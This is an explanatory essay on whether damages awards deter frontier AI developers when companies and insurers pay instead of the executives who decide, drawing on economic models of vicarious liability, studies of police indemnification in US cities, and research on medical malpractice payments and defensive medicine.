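# Does liability deter AI developers when the company pays the damages and not the people who decided?

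## How the cost of a damages award is passed to the people who decide

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another for harm. They compensate the person harmed and give everyone else a reason to avoid causing such harm, which lawyers and economists call deterrence. Deterrence is easier to picture when a careless driver pays out of her own savings than when the defendant is a hospital, a carmaker or a city. When an organisation is liable, the money usually comes from the organisation or its insurer (the payer) and not from the person whose choice created the risk (the decision-maker).

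This gap matters for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that US regulation of how they build and release models is so limited that lawsuits after the fact will, for now, be the main legal check on them. Whether such suits can change what a chief executive or a head of research decides depends on how much of the cost reaches that person.

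### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. The most general tort is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company owes this duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. For that reason, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that negligence law already covers AI developers. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The owner of a damaged machine would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Courts judge care partly by industry standards and by whether the defendant broke a safety statute.

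Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and seldom add new ones. Product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and the mix differs between US states. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object.

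Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter serious misconduct. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives an economic reason for awarding more than the loss, which is that some wrongdoers escape liability. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal to the full harm. Most viable claims, however, end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case before any judgment.

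Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer was careful. The employee remains liable too, and the plaintiff may collect from either, but in practice collects from the one with money. An organisation indemnifies an employee, officer or director when it pays damages or legal costs that the person owes, as when a US city pays for its police officers. A liability insurer pays claims in return for a premium. Companies usually also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims made against their directors and executives personally.

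### How damages deter a firm

In the standard economic model, which Shavell sets out, a firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys less safety than the last. An accident does harm H. The total cost to society is therefore

x + p(x)H,

and the best level of care, x\*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. At x\* the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

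If a court sets damages equal to H, a strictly liable firm pays for both the care and the harm. Its own costs are x + p(x)H, so it chooses x\* in its own interest. Under negligence, the court treats x\* as reasonable care. A firm that spends x\* owes nothing when accidents happen, while a firm that spends less owes damages and can expect to pay more than x\* in total. The firm therefore chooses x\* under this rule too. The rules differ in who bears the harm that remains despite reasonable care. A strictly liable firm pays for that harm and passes it on in its prices, so customers buy less of a dangerous product. Under negligence, the victims bear it, and the firm sells too much.

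The argument so far treats the firm as a single decision-maker that bears all of its losses. It leaves out the people inside the firm, who earn salaries and bonuses and have superiors to satisfy.

### Why employers pay

Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), argues that making the employer liable as well as the employee would make almost no difference if employees could pay any judgment in full and bargain with their employers at no cost, because the two would agree to divide the damages in the same way under either rule. But most employees cannot pay a large judgment. An employee with $50,000 has little financial reason to care about harm beyond $50,000, and an employer who owes nothing has no reason to press for more care. The employer may even gain by hiring people who have no assets.

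Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm its employees cause. The employer has more money to lose than they do, and it can supervise them, train them, buy safer equipment and dismiss those who are careless. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) notes that an outsider may find it very expensive to discover which of a firm's many employees made the mistake, while the firm itself may be able to find out.

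An employer's payment of damages changes an employee's conduct only if the employer acts on it, and Sykes argues that the effect depends largely on what the employer can observe. If the employer can cheaply observe whether employees take precautions, it can require precautions and dismiss anyone who skips them. Modest penalties are enough because detection is certain. If it can observe only whether an accident happened, it has to tie pay to the outcome, and the penalty soon reaches the limit of what the employee can lose. In principle, employers may also recover the damages from the employee at fault. Sykes reports that they very rarely do, though the studies he cites date from the 1940s and 1950s.

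Usually the worst a firm can do to an employee is dismiss her. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, models the effects of this limit. In his model the firm is strictly liable, cannot observe care, and employs people without savings, so its harshest penalty is to pay nothing after an accident. While damages are small, the firm can cut pay by the full amount of the damages, and the employee takes as much care as the firm would like. Once damages pass a first threshold, the penalty cannot grow, and a larger award has no effect on the employee's care until damages pass a second threshold. Above the second threshold, the firm finds it worthwhile to pay more than the market wage so that she has more to lose, but she still takes less care than the damages would justify.

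Shavell gives the example of a console operator at a nuclear power plant who earns $50,000 and whose error could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of injuries. The firm might raise his pay to $70,000 if the extra care he then took saved it more than $20,000 in expected liability. A wage of $120,000 might be better for society, because the extra pay is a cost to the firm but, for society as a whole, only a transfer from the firm to him.

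Executives differ from console operators. They have savings and shares, and they often take a risk knowingly, whereas an operator makes a mistake. They are also closer to the people who would punish them, or are those people themselves. Kraakman reports an argument about securities fraud by the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney, that corporate liability may deter little when top managers commit the wrong to protect their own positions, especially when the firm is close to bankruptcy. Such limits led Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, to examine penalties on individuals in addition to corporate liability. According to Kraakman, they favour such penalties where a firm cannot punish its own staff severely enough, with a matching reduction in what the firm pays.

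### An executive and a founder

Suppose an AI developer can run a $20m safety test before it launches a model, and the test lowers the chance of a $1bn damages award from 5% to 2%. This cuts the firm's expected damages by $30m, so testing saves it $10m on average.

However, an executive makes the decision, not the firm. She owns 0.5% of the shares and will receive a $1m bonus if the model launches on time. The test would delay the launch and lose her the bonus. A founder might have the same bonus but own 20% of the shares.

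| | Executive | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | 0.5% | 20% |
| Share of the $20m test cost | $100,000 | $4m |
| Bonus lost by testing | $1m | $1m |
| Total loss from testing | $1.1m | $5m |
| Expected loss from not testing (share of $30m) | $150,000 | $6m |
| Choice | Skips the test | Tests |

Both decision-makers face the same award and the same bonus, but they own different shares of the company. The firm's $10m gain from testing is worth only $50,000 to the executive, so she makes more by skipping the testing if her launch bonus is above $50,000. With a $1m bonus, a decision-maker would need to own more than 10% of the company to make more from testing than from the bonus.

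Larger awards are a clumsy remedy, because an award that reached the executive only through her shares would have to exceed about $7.3bn before she ran the test. A personal penalty could be much smaller. Her expected loss is $950,000 higher if she runs the test than if she skips it. A 3% chance of losing a further $32m or so would offset that difference, so she would change her choice if the award brought her that loss on top of the $5m her shares would lose. Dismissal counts towards the $32m, but a job that pays $3m a year would have to last more than ten years to be worth that much.

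A much cheaper remedy is for the board to make the bonus depend on completing the test instead of on the launch date. She then loses $100,000 by testing and $1.15m by not testing (the $1m bonus and the same $150,000 as before), so she tests. This is Sykes's case of conduct that the employer can observe. The original example therefore assumes that the board does not know the test matters, cannot tell a thorough test from a perfunctory one, or wants the launch date badly enough not to ask. This is plausible where the staff understand a new model much better than the directors do, but the assumption fails if the board is well informed.

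These calculations leave out several other factors. If an insurer covers half the award and charges the same premium whether or not the firm tests, the founder's expected loss from not testing falls to $3m, so he too skips the test. Insolvency also limits the loss, since a company worth less than $1bn cannot lose the full $1bn. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can separate a claim from a final judgment, and by then the executive may have sold her shares and left. However, plenty of people would give up a bonus to avoid injuring strangers, and for them the calculations overstate the problem.

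The example also leaves out the possibility that the test increases liability. If the test finds a danger and the company launches anyway, the record of that finding may help a plaintiff. For this kind of reason, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Kraakman describes a similar argument by Arlen that when firms monitor their own staff, what they learn may prevent some misconduct but also makes them more likely to be liable for the rest.

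### Four routes back to the decision-maker

A payment by the company or its insurer can still hurt the person who made the decision. Most directly, the company can respond to a settlement by cutting her bonus, dismissing her or charging the sum to her department's budget. A smaller budget can hurt her even if her salary stays the same, because it leaves her with fewer staff and projects. But someone above her has to connect the payment with her decision and want to act on it, which is most likely in the middle of an organisation and least likely at the top.

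Reputational deterrence comes from the expected loss of customers, investors, staff or standing once misconduct becomes known. A lawsuit can add to it by making facts public. In the version of Shavell's model where customers can see how dangerous each firm's product is, they pay less for the more dangerous ones, and firms take proper care even without liability. This effect is weaker when the product harms strangers instead of customers, because the buyers then lose nothing themselves. Lost sales, like the damages award, affect an executive only through her small shareholding. But damage to her own reputation stays with her when she changes jobs, and no company can fully reimburse her for it.

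Litigation is also a burden regardless of who wins or who pays. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, including in depositions, where lawyers question witnesses before trial. The company can pay for an executive's lawyer, but she must testify about what she knew herself. Procedural deterrence is deterrence by these burdens of time, money and testimony. It is poorly targeted, because careful people also get sued, and someone who dreads discovery can respond by writing less down as well as by acting more safely. An early settlement can also spare an executive the deposition.

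An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to act before any harm occurs, by inspecting the risk, charging careless firms more and refusing to insure the worst of them. Shavell shows that when insurers can observe care and price it correctly, an insured firm has the same reason to be careful as an uninsured one. When they cannot, insurance weakens that incentive, and firms end up with policies that cover only part of the loss. For the executive in the example, a discount for testing matters less than a refusal to cover untested models. If testing lowered the premium by $30m, the saving would go to the company, and her share would again be $150,000. A policy that excluded untested models could prevent her from launching one, provided the company will not launch uninsured.

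## Police misconduct: cities pay for their officers

In the United States, a person whose constitutional rights are violated by a police officer can sue the officer under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute. Vicarious liability does not apply to these claims, so to win against the city as well, the plaintiff has to prove that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Legally, an officer who beats a suspect therefore owes the damages himself. The Supreme Court assumed that officers would pay personally when it developed qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. One justification for the doctrine is that officers who feared for their own savings would police too timidly.

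### What officers pay

Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) tested the assumption. Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sent public records requests to the 70 largest US law enforcement agencies and to 70 small and mid-sized ones chosen at random. She asked how much plaintiffs had received in cases resolved between 2006 and 2011, and how much of that officers had paid. She obtained answers covering 44 of the large agencies and 37 of the smaller ones, which together employed almost a fifth of the country's officers.

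In the 44 large jurisdictions, plaintiffs received roughly $735m in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers contributed in about 0.41% of those cases and paid at most $171,300, or 0.02% of the money. Governments paid the rest. Nearly all the officers who contributed worked in New York, where the median contribution was $2,125. The largest contribution in the study was $25,000, from an officer in Cleveland. Officers in the smaller agencies paid nothing. Plaintiffs also won more than $3.9m in punitive damages against officers. Schwartz reports that officers paid none of it, although Los Angeles refused to cover one award of $300.

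These figures are imprecise. At least 19 of the large jurisdictions kept no formal record of when they had refused to indemnify an officer, so their staff answered from memory. Schwartz could not check much of what officials told her. But plausible errors would not change the finding that officers paid almost nothing. Even if they had paid ten times the reported amount, their share would have been only 0.2%.

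Rules against indemnification made little difference. El Paso told Schwartz that it never indemnifies its officers, yet the city paid settlements on their behalf. Several jurisdictions prohibit using public money for punitive damages, but government lawyers there either settled after the verdict, so that no punitive judgment remained, or broke the rule and paid. Cities also paid in full for officers they had disciplined or fired, and for some who faced criminal prosecution.

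Governments chose to make most of these payments. Schwartz (2020), in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism All the Way Down*, points out that state and local indemnification provisions leave officials considerable discretion over whom to cover. Some government lawyers used that discretion to warn that the officer might have to pay alone. This helped them get smaller settlements and punitive awards, which the government then paid anyway.

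### Whose budget bears the cost

Even if officers do not pay, a police department that bears the cost of their misconduct might have a reason to control them. In *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz collected the budgeting rules of 100 jurisdictions and found that about half of the police departments contributed to the cost. Among the 62 largest agencies, 36 contributed to settlements, judgments or a central fund that paid them. Among 38 smaller ones, 14 contributed to payouts or to insurance premiums. Most scholars who had considered the question had assumed that departments do not bear the cost, because the money comes from the city's general fund, and several had proposed charging the department instead.

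However, departments that pay for lawsuits on paper often lose no money. In several jurisdictions, the government gives the police a separate allocation for lawsuits. If the allocation is $10m and payouts come to $8m, the department cannot spend the remaining $2m on overtime or patrol cars. If payouts come to $13m, the general fund covers the extra $3m. The department has the same amount to spend on policing in both cases, so its chief gains nothing financially from preventing a lawsuit.

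Civil rights payouts are small relative to a large agency's budget. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's payouts averaged about $8.9m a year, which was 0.3% of the department's budget and 0.04% of the county's. Payouts can be a much larger burden for a small town. Inkster, Michigan, which has about 25,000 residents, raised property taxes by an average of $178 per household to pay a $1.37m settlement in a case involving one officer. None of the agencies whose cities paid from general funds told Schwartz that lawsuits had affected their own finances.

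There is little evidence on whether police departments behave better when they bear the cost of misconduct. Some officials told Schwartz that liability costs had led them to reduce risks, while others said they would have done so anyway. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from outside policing. New York City's comptroller reported that the city's public hospital corporation began managing its risks and cut its litigation costs once it had to pay its own claims. This supports making police departments pay their own claims, but litigation costs can fall because lawyers defend claims better, even if staff injure just as many people.

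### Votes and money

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson raised a more basic objection in *Making Government Pay* (2000). Damages deter a private firm because they reduce the profits its owners want. A city has no such owners. Its mayor does not personally gain money when the city avoids a lawsuit or lose money when it pays damages, but can lose an election. Levinson therefore argued that governments respond "to votes, not dollars", and that a payment affects their conduct only if it hurts them politically.

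Politicians may lose little support over payouts, because the expense is spread across all taxpayers and the people whom the police mistreat are often few and poorly organised. Aggressive policing may also be popular. In an example of Levinson's that Schwartz cites, a police official lets his officers use unconstitutional chokeholds as long as he thinks the reduction in crime is worth more than the damages. Other scholars suggest that a city might respond to large payouts by giving the police more money, since voters reward politicians who look tough on crime. Levinson concluded that the results of making governments pay were "as likely to be perverse as beneficial".

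Myriam Gilles replied in 2001 that damages do have political effects. A lawsuit brings misconduct to public attention, uncovers documents and attaches blame to named officials, and newspapers can report the size of the payout. The city also has to take the money from something else that voters want. Some politicians seem to notice. Lawrence Rosenthal, a former deputy head of Chicago's law department, recalled that Mayor Daley was "always yelling at me about the size of tort judgments". In El Paso, the city council approves settlements, and its members ask whether the department disciplined the officer or changed its policy.

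These anecdotes show that payouts can annoy a mayor, but not that they change policing. A mayor who dislikes large judgments can tell his lawyers to fight harder. Eighteen of the largest cities and counties, including San Diego and New Orleans, told Schwartz that no office kept a record of how much they spent each year on lawsuits involving the police. If nobody has added up these costs, they probably don't matter much in local politics. Gilles's argument is more convincing for the rare case that makes the news, and Schwartz also thinks that high-profile cases and very large awards may change behaviour where routine ones do not.

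### What departments learn from lawsuits

To prevent lawsuits, a police chief needs to know which officers and practices cause them. *Police Indemnification* summarises what Schwartz found in two earlier articles, *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) and *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012). Most departments did not track which officers plaintiffs had sued, what the plaintiffs alleged, what evidence came out or how the cases ended. Many investigated an allegation in a lawsuit, or retrained the officer, only if someone separately brought it to the attention of senior staff.

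Part of the explanation is that the police cause the harm, but the law department defends the case and the treasury pays the damages. Each can do its job properly without anyone asking whether the same officer or tactic keeps appearing in these cases. The city's lawyers may learn a great deal about an incident during discovery, but their task is to close the case.

A few agencies did study their lawsuits. Schwartz describes how outside reviewers examined misconduct cases at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department and the police departments in Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. The reviewers could learn things from lawsuits that the departments had missed, because internal investigations of complaints are often incomplete and a plaintiff's lawyer has a financial reason to find every witness. But only about 1% of people who believe the police mistreated them sue, so a department that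 relied on lawsuits alone would miss most of its officers' misconduct.

A special commission investigated the Los Angeles County sheriff after several years of large settlements and judgments, so liability helped bring about the outside scrutiny. Gilles's argument predicts this sequence, in which payouts draw political attention and that attention leads to reform. But most departments were also paying claims, and they did not respond this way. Paying claims gave a department access to useful information, but it did not give anyone a strong reason to read it.

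### Insurers that set conditions

Large cities mostly pay claims from their own funds. Small towns usually buy insurance or join a risk pool, a common fund that many local governments pay into, because a single judgment might exceed their reserves. Mid-sized cities use both their own funds and outside coverage, and about 30% of them buy insurance directly on the commercial market, according to the LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*.

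John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) that these insurers' policies are broad and often cover punitive damages and even intentional acts such as assault. Such cover weakens a town's reason to prevent misconduct, a problem known as moral hazard, but it gives the insurer a reason to prevent it. The industry calls an insurer's efforts to reduce claims "loss prevention". An insurer that handles claims from hundreds of towns can see which practices lead to lawsuits and press its customers to adopt better training and written policies on matters such as the use of force. If a town refuses, the insurer can raise its premium or threaten to end its cover.

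Schwartz's interviews for *How Governments Pay* support this account. Officials in smaller jurisdictions told her that after a spike in lawsuits, an insurer may require a department to change its policies and personnel to stay insured. Some departments that did not comply lost their insurance and closed. This pressure does not depend on whose budget pays the premium, because a chief will notice that the town is about to close his department even if he would barely notice a higher premium in the town's accounts.

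This is the clearest case in policing of liability reaching the people who make decisions, and it works because the insurer can withhold something the town needs. However, Rappaport's research is qualitative, and it documents what insurers ask for without measuring how many injuries they prevent. Scholars still disagree about how much insurers do to promote reform. Rappaport expects them to do best with excessive force, where the harm is expensive and the claim comes soon after it. An insurer has less reason to prevent a wrongful conviction that may come to light twenty years later, when another company may hold the policy, and it has no reason to prevent misconduct that never leads to a claim.

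### What an indemnified officer still fears

A lawsuit can hurt an officer even when the city pays the damages. John Jeffries, a law professor who taught police officers at the FBI Academy for nearly twenty years, noticed how much they hated the idea of being sued, even when they were confident they would not have to pay. Schwartz lists several possible reasons. A pending lawsuit can make it harder to get a loan or sell a house. Depositions and court appearances are unpleasant and take time. Some cities don't decide whether to indemnify an officer until the case is over, which leaves the officer uncertain for years. Officers may also worry about discipline or promotion, although the evidence suggests that lawsuits seldom do much damage to their careers.

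Researchers have studied whether this dislike affects what officers do. In a survey of 50 officers in Pennsylvania, 62% said that civil suits deter the police. Yet 87% of the state officers, 95% of the municipal officers and all of the university officers in the same survey did not list a lawsuit among their top ten thoughts when stopping a car or dealing with a member of the public. The survey was tiny, but larger studies suggest the same thing. In Cincinnati, Kenneth Novak and colleagues combined a survey with observation of thousands of encounters between officers and the public. Concern about liability did not seem to do much to restrain officers who started aggressive encounters, and officers who had already been sued were more aggressive than the rest.

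The last finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because aggressive officers attract more lawsuits and might have been even more aggressive if nobody had sued them. Qualified immunity may also have reduced the fear that the researchers were trying to measure. Still, the studies give little support to the idea that the burden of litigation deters officers when damages do not. Officers say in surveys that they dislike lawsuits, but that dislike seems to fade during an arrest, when they may have only seconds to decide.

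### Colorado's experiment with a personal share

Abolishing qualified immunity would let more plaintiffs win, but it would not change who pays them. In *Imagining a World Without Qualified Immunity*, a series for Reason, Schwartz argues that indemnification and city budgeting would still dampen the effect of lawsuits on governments, though abolition might put other kinds of pressure on them. In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 20-217, which lets people sue police officers for violating the state constitution and denies the officers qualified immunity.

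The law still requires the employer to indemnify the officer in most cases. If the employer determines that the officer did not act in good faith and with a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, the officer owes 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. The employer pays any part of that share the officer cannot afford. On a $200,000 judgment, the officer's share would be $10,000. The share stops rising once the judgment reaches $500,000, so an officer would owe the same $25,000 on a $5 million judgment.

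This is a large sum for an individual officer, and would have equalled the largest contribution that Schwartz found anywhere in six years of records. But the employer decides whether the exception applies, which weakens the rule. Cities that broke their own rules to pay for officers have no obvious reason to become strict when the decision is theirs, particularly if they need to recruit.

The effect of the personal share on conduct is hard to isolate. The same law required body cameras, banned chokeholds, restricted the use of deadly force and made it easier for the state to end an officer's career. It also took effect during a pandemic and nationwide protests against the police. If misconduct in Colorado fell after 2020, any of these could be the reason. A convincing test would have to compare departments that enforced the personal share with similar ones that did not.

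### From a city to a company

Companies have most of the same reasons as cities to indemnify their staff, including the need to recruit people who could work elsewhere. The police cases suggest that banning indemnification would achieve little if the company could settle the claim itself and have the individual dropped from the lawsuit, and that charging a settlement to the team responsible will work only if the team can keep the money it saves. An AI developer whose lawyers don't tell its engineers what they learn from claims would have the same problem as most police departments.

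The largest difference between companies and cities is ownership. A company's shareholders lose money when it pays damages, and they can press the board to replace the people responsible. In a city, the loss must first affect how people vote. Levinson's objection is therefore much weaker for a founder who owns much of the company than for a salaried executive, who may care about a successful launch much as a police chief cares about the crime rate.

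A city also cannot stop policing just because it has become expensive. It may disband its own department, but someone else then has to patrol the same streets. A company can withdraw a product, raise its price or leave the market, so liability can reduce the amount of a dangerous activity even if it doesn't make each decision more careful. But a city can usually raise taxes to pay a judgment, as Inkster did, whereas a company may become insolvent.

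The officers in the Cincinnati study made decisions on the street, with little time to think about a deposition. Executives usually decide whether to release a product over weeks or months, with advice from lawyers. The prospect of testifying under oath should therefore influence executives more than patrol officers, if it can influence anyone.

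## Medical malpractice: insurers and hospitals pay for doctors

Few claims of medical malpractice, which is negligence in the care of patients, succeed in court. Fewer than one claim in 20 reaches a verdict, and patients lose about 80% of trials, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by David Studdert and Mark Hall quoted in Guts and Growth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). About a third of claims end in a paid settlement. Patients drop the rest, or courts dismiss them.

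Medicine offers better evidence on deterrence than policing does, because researchers can compare doctors who faced different liability. US states changed their malpractice laws at different times, and military rules stopped some patients from suing while others in the same hospital could sue. Someone other than the doctor nearly always paid the damages.

### What doctors pay

Texas required commercial insurers to report how much each party paid on every sizeable malpractice claim. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler, Silver and colleagues, 2007) used these reports to study 9,525 paid claims against doctors that closed between 1990 and 2003. Doctors paid something beyond their insurance in 62 of them (0.65%). *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) extended the period to 1988–2005 and found 77 such payments in 12,383 claims.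 These payments came to $15.9m of the roughly $3.8bn paid in total (0.4%), or just over $30 a year for each doctor in Texas. Including another $18m that doctors paid in deductibles, their share was still below 1%.

Doctors seldom paid anything, even when they lost at trial. Zeiler and colleagues found that doctors contributed money in nine of 196 cases that patients won before a jury. Insurers paid more than the policy required in 35 of those 196 cases, possibly because a Texas insurer that rejects a settlement offer within the policy limit can end up owing the whole verdict.

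Patients' lawyers have good reasons not to pursue a doctor's savings. Silver and colleagues imagine an insurer that offers its full $500,000 limit to settle a claim against a doctor with another $250,000 in assets. A patient who refuses and goes to trial for $750,000 risks losing the $500,000. She would need a better than two-in-three chance of winning for the trial to be worthwhile, even before counting its delay and cost.

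The policy limit therefore works as a cap on damages, and the doctor chooses it. Adjusted for inflation, the average limit in the Texas data fell by more than half between 1986 and 2003. A doctor who buys less insurance runs a slightly higher risk of paying personally, but is also a less attractive target for a lawsuit.

Texas may be unusual, because its law protects a debtor's home from creditors no matter how much the home is worth. Silver and colleagues reply that many other states also shield doctors' assets, and that nobody has shown that malpractice claims threaten doctors with insolvency in any state.

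### Premiums and the doctor's own record

An insurer could pass the cost back to a careless doctor by raising her premium. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers long agreed that insurers seldom did so and rarely restricted what a doctor could do or required extra training. Later research by the economist Shirley Svorny found that insurers put more pressure on doctors. Many insurers examine a doctor's claims history before renewing a policy, and one large Florida insurer had surcharges of 50% to 500% for doctors with past claims. Doctors whom ordinary insurers reject may have to buy cover from specialist companies at up to five times the price.

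Most doctors' malpractice premiums depend mainly on factors other than how careful they are. TMLT's *Limits of liability and Texas tort reform*, a malpractice insurer's guide for doctors, says that insurers typically set premiums by location and specialty, with claims history as one of several further factors. According to the guide, the factor doctors control most is how much cover they buy.

Insurers have a sensible reason not to react strongly to one claim. Studdert told Medical Xpress (2019) that a single claim is a weak signal of poor care, whereas several paid claims in a short period are an important signal. Most doctors go many years without a paid claim, so an insurer that looks only at claims cannot tell a careful doctor from a careless one who has been lucky. Premiums can put pressure on the small group of doctors with bad records, but they give other doctors little reason to take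 more care.

### Doctors with repeated claims

*Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens to the small group of doctors who account for a large share of malpractice claims. The study covered 480,894 doctors and 68,956 paid claims from 2003 to 2015. According to The Hospitalist, 89% of the doctors had no paid claims and 9% had one. The other 2% accounted for about 40% of the claims.

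Doctors with more claims were more likely to stop practising. According to Clay Smith's summary, doctors with one claim had 9% higher odds of leaving, and those with five or more had 45% higher odds. Among those who stayed, doctors with more claims were more likely to move into smaller practices or work alone. Studdert considered solo practice the worst place for a doctor who might endanger patients, because a doctor working alone has fewer colleagues to notice mistakes.

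The study cannot show that the claims caused these changes. Declining skills, for example, may lead a doctor both to be sued and to retire early. If the claims did cause the changes, their effect on safety was mixed, because some risky doctors left medicine while others moved to places with less supervision.

### A record that depends on who pays

Studdert and colleagues took their data on malpractice claims from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990. Congress wanted to stop incompetent doctors from escaping their records by moving to another hospital or state, according to ECRI's *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2016). An insurer or anyone else who pays a malpractice claim for a doctor must report the payment and the doctor's name. Hospitals must check the register before they let a doctor treat patients there, and again every two years, as PolicyRisk's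 *National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB)* explains. A payment that costs the doctor no money can therefore still damage her career.

The register may help explain why doctors with several claims were no more likely than others to move to another area. A doctor gains little by moving if the next hospital will see the same record. But the study has no data from before 1990, so it cannot show whether the register had any effect.

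Hospitals can often keep a payment off a doctor's record. Suppose a patient sues both a surgeon and the hospital that employs him. The hospital's lawyers offer to settle if the patient drops the surgeon from the case, and she agrees because she receives the same money either way. The hospital then pays as the only remaining defendant, and nobody files a report about the surgeon. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls this the "corporate shield" loophole and argues that the rules allowing it contradict the statute.

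The manoeuvre does not always work. HeplerBroom's *Medical Malpractice Payments for Individual Practitioners*, a law firm's guide, warns that the exception applies only under strict conditions, to doctors whom the plaintiff dismissed well before the settlement. Doctors may also have to tell licensing boards, insurers or employers about a settlement that the register omits. The guide describes another exception for doctors who pay the settlement themselves, so a doctor with enough savings can pay to avoid damage to their reputation.

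Public Citizen petitioned the government in 2014 to close the loophole and sued in 2016 to force an answer. The agency that runs the register refused that September, according to LegalReader's *HRSA Refuses to Close the “Corporate Shield” Loophole for Malpractice Reporting* (2016). It is hard to know how often hospitals use the loophole, because the claims it covers are not reported. Studdert and colleagues' figures probably miss some claims for this reason. The number of paid claims on the register fell by 75% in about 20 years, and the loophole could explain part of that fall, along with changes in the law and greater openness about errors.

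In these cases, the hospital's payment protects the doctor's reputation as well as her finances. An employer that wants to protect a valued employee can settle on the condition that she isn't named, and the plaintiff has little reason to refuse.

### Patients who could not sue

Liability might still change how doctors practise, even though they pay so little. Frakes and Gruber tested this in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), using US Military Health System records from 2003 to 2013. In those years, active-duty personnel could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their dependants could, and so could retirees. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital could also sue.

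Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients with patients who could sue both on and off base, such as dependants, because military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways. For example, Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better outcomes from childbirth care off base. Suppose active-duty patients received 12% less care on base than off it, while dependants received 7% less. The dependants' 7% would reflect other differences between the hospitals, and the active-duty patients' inability to sue on base would explain their additional five percentage points. As a second test, Frakes and Gruber studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

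Both methods gave a similar result. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures including deaths and hospital readmissions. They describe the evidence as suggestive.

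Under the Gonzalez Act of 1976, a patient who sues over a military doctor's negligence sues the federal government, and the doctor owes nothing. The comparison with dependants on base therefore measures how doctors respond to lawsuits when they will never pay the damages. They ordered more care when a lawsuit was possible, so something other than having to pay damages must have influenced them. It may have been the prospect of an investigation, pressure from superiors or habits learned in training.

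The extra care did not measurably help patients. Doctors call such care defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatment that do more to protect the doctor from a lawsuit than the patient from disease. But active-duty personnel are healthier than most patients, so modest harm from doing fewer tests could be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, while doctors paid for each test have another reason to order it.

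### Caps on damages and patient safety

Many states limit non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and other losses that have no market price. If a jury awards $300,000 for lost earnings and $2m for pain, a $250,000 cap reduces the total from $2.3m to $550,000. Lawyers who work for a share of the award then turn down more cases. Texas introduced a cap in September 2003, along with other restrictions on lawsuits. According to Silver and colleagues, the state averaged 837 large paid malpractice cases a year between 1988 and 2005, and 506 a year after the reforms took effect.

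Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied whether hospitals became more dangerous after states capped malpractice damages. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, before and after the change. They measured safety with Patient Safety Indicators, which a federal agency developed to count adverse events in hospitals. Preventable adverse events became more common in the states with caps, relative to the others. The journal version reports this effect for certain non-fatal events.

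This is the most direct evidence in medicine that liability prevents injuries even though insurers pay. But it rests on five states, and states often cap damages when their malpractice insurance market is in trouble, so other things may have changed at the same time. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used a national survey of hospital records and similar quality measures, and found no evidence that care deteriorated after caps. It found signs of improvement when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. If these findings are right, what the law requires of doctors may matter more than the size of the award.

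### Why the studies disagree

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between liability and the quality of care. None of the evidence linked greater liability to fewer avoidable hospitalisations or readmissions. Twelve studies used other measures, such as patient satisfaction or whether staff followed recommended procedures. Seven found no association, and five found a significant one in some of their analyses. The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

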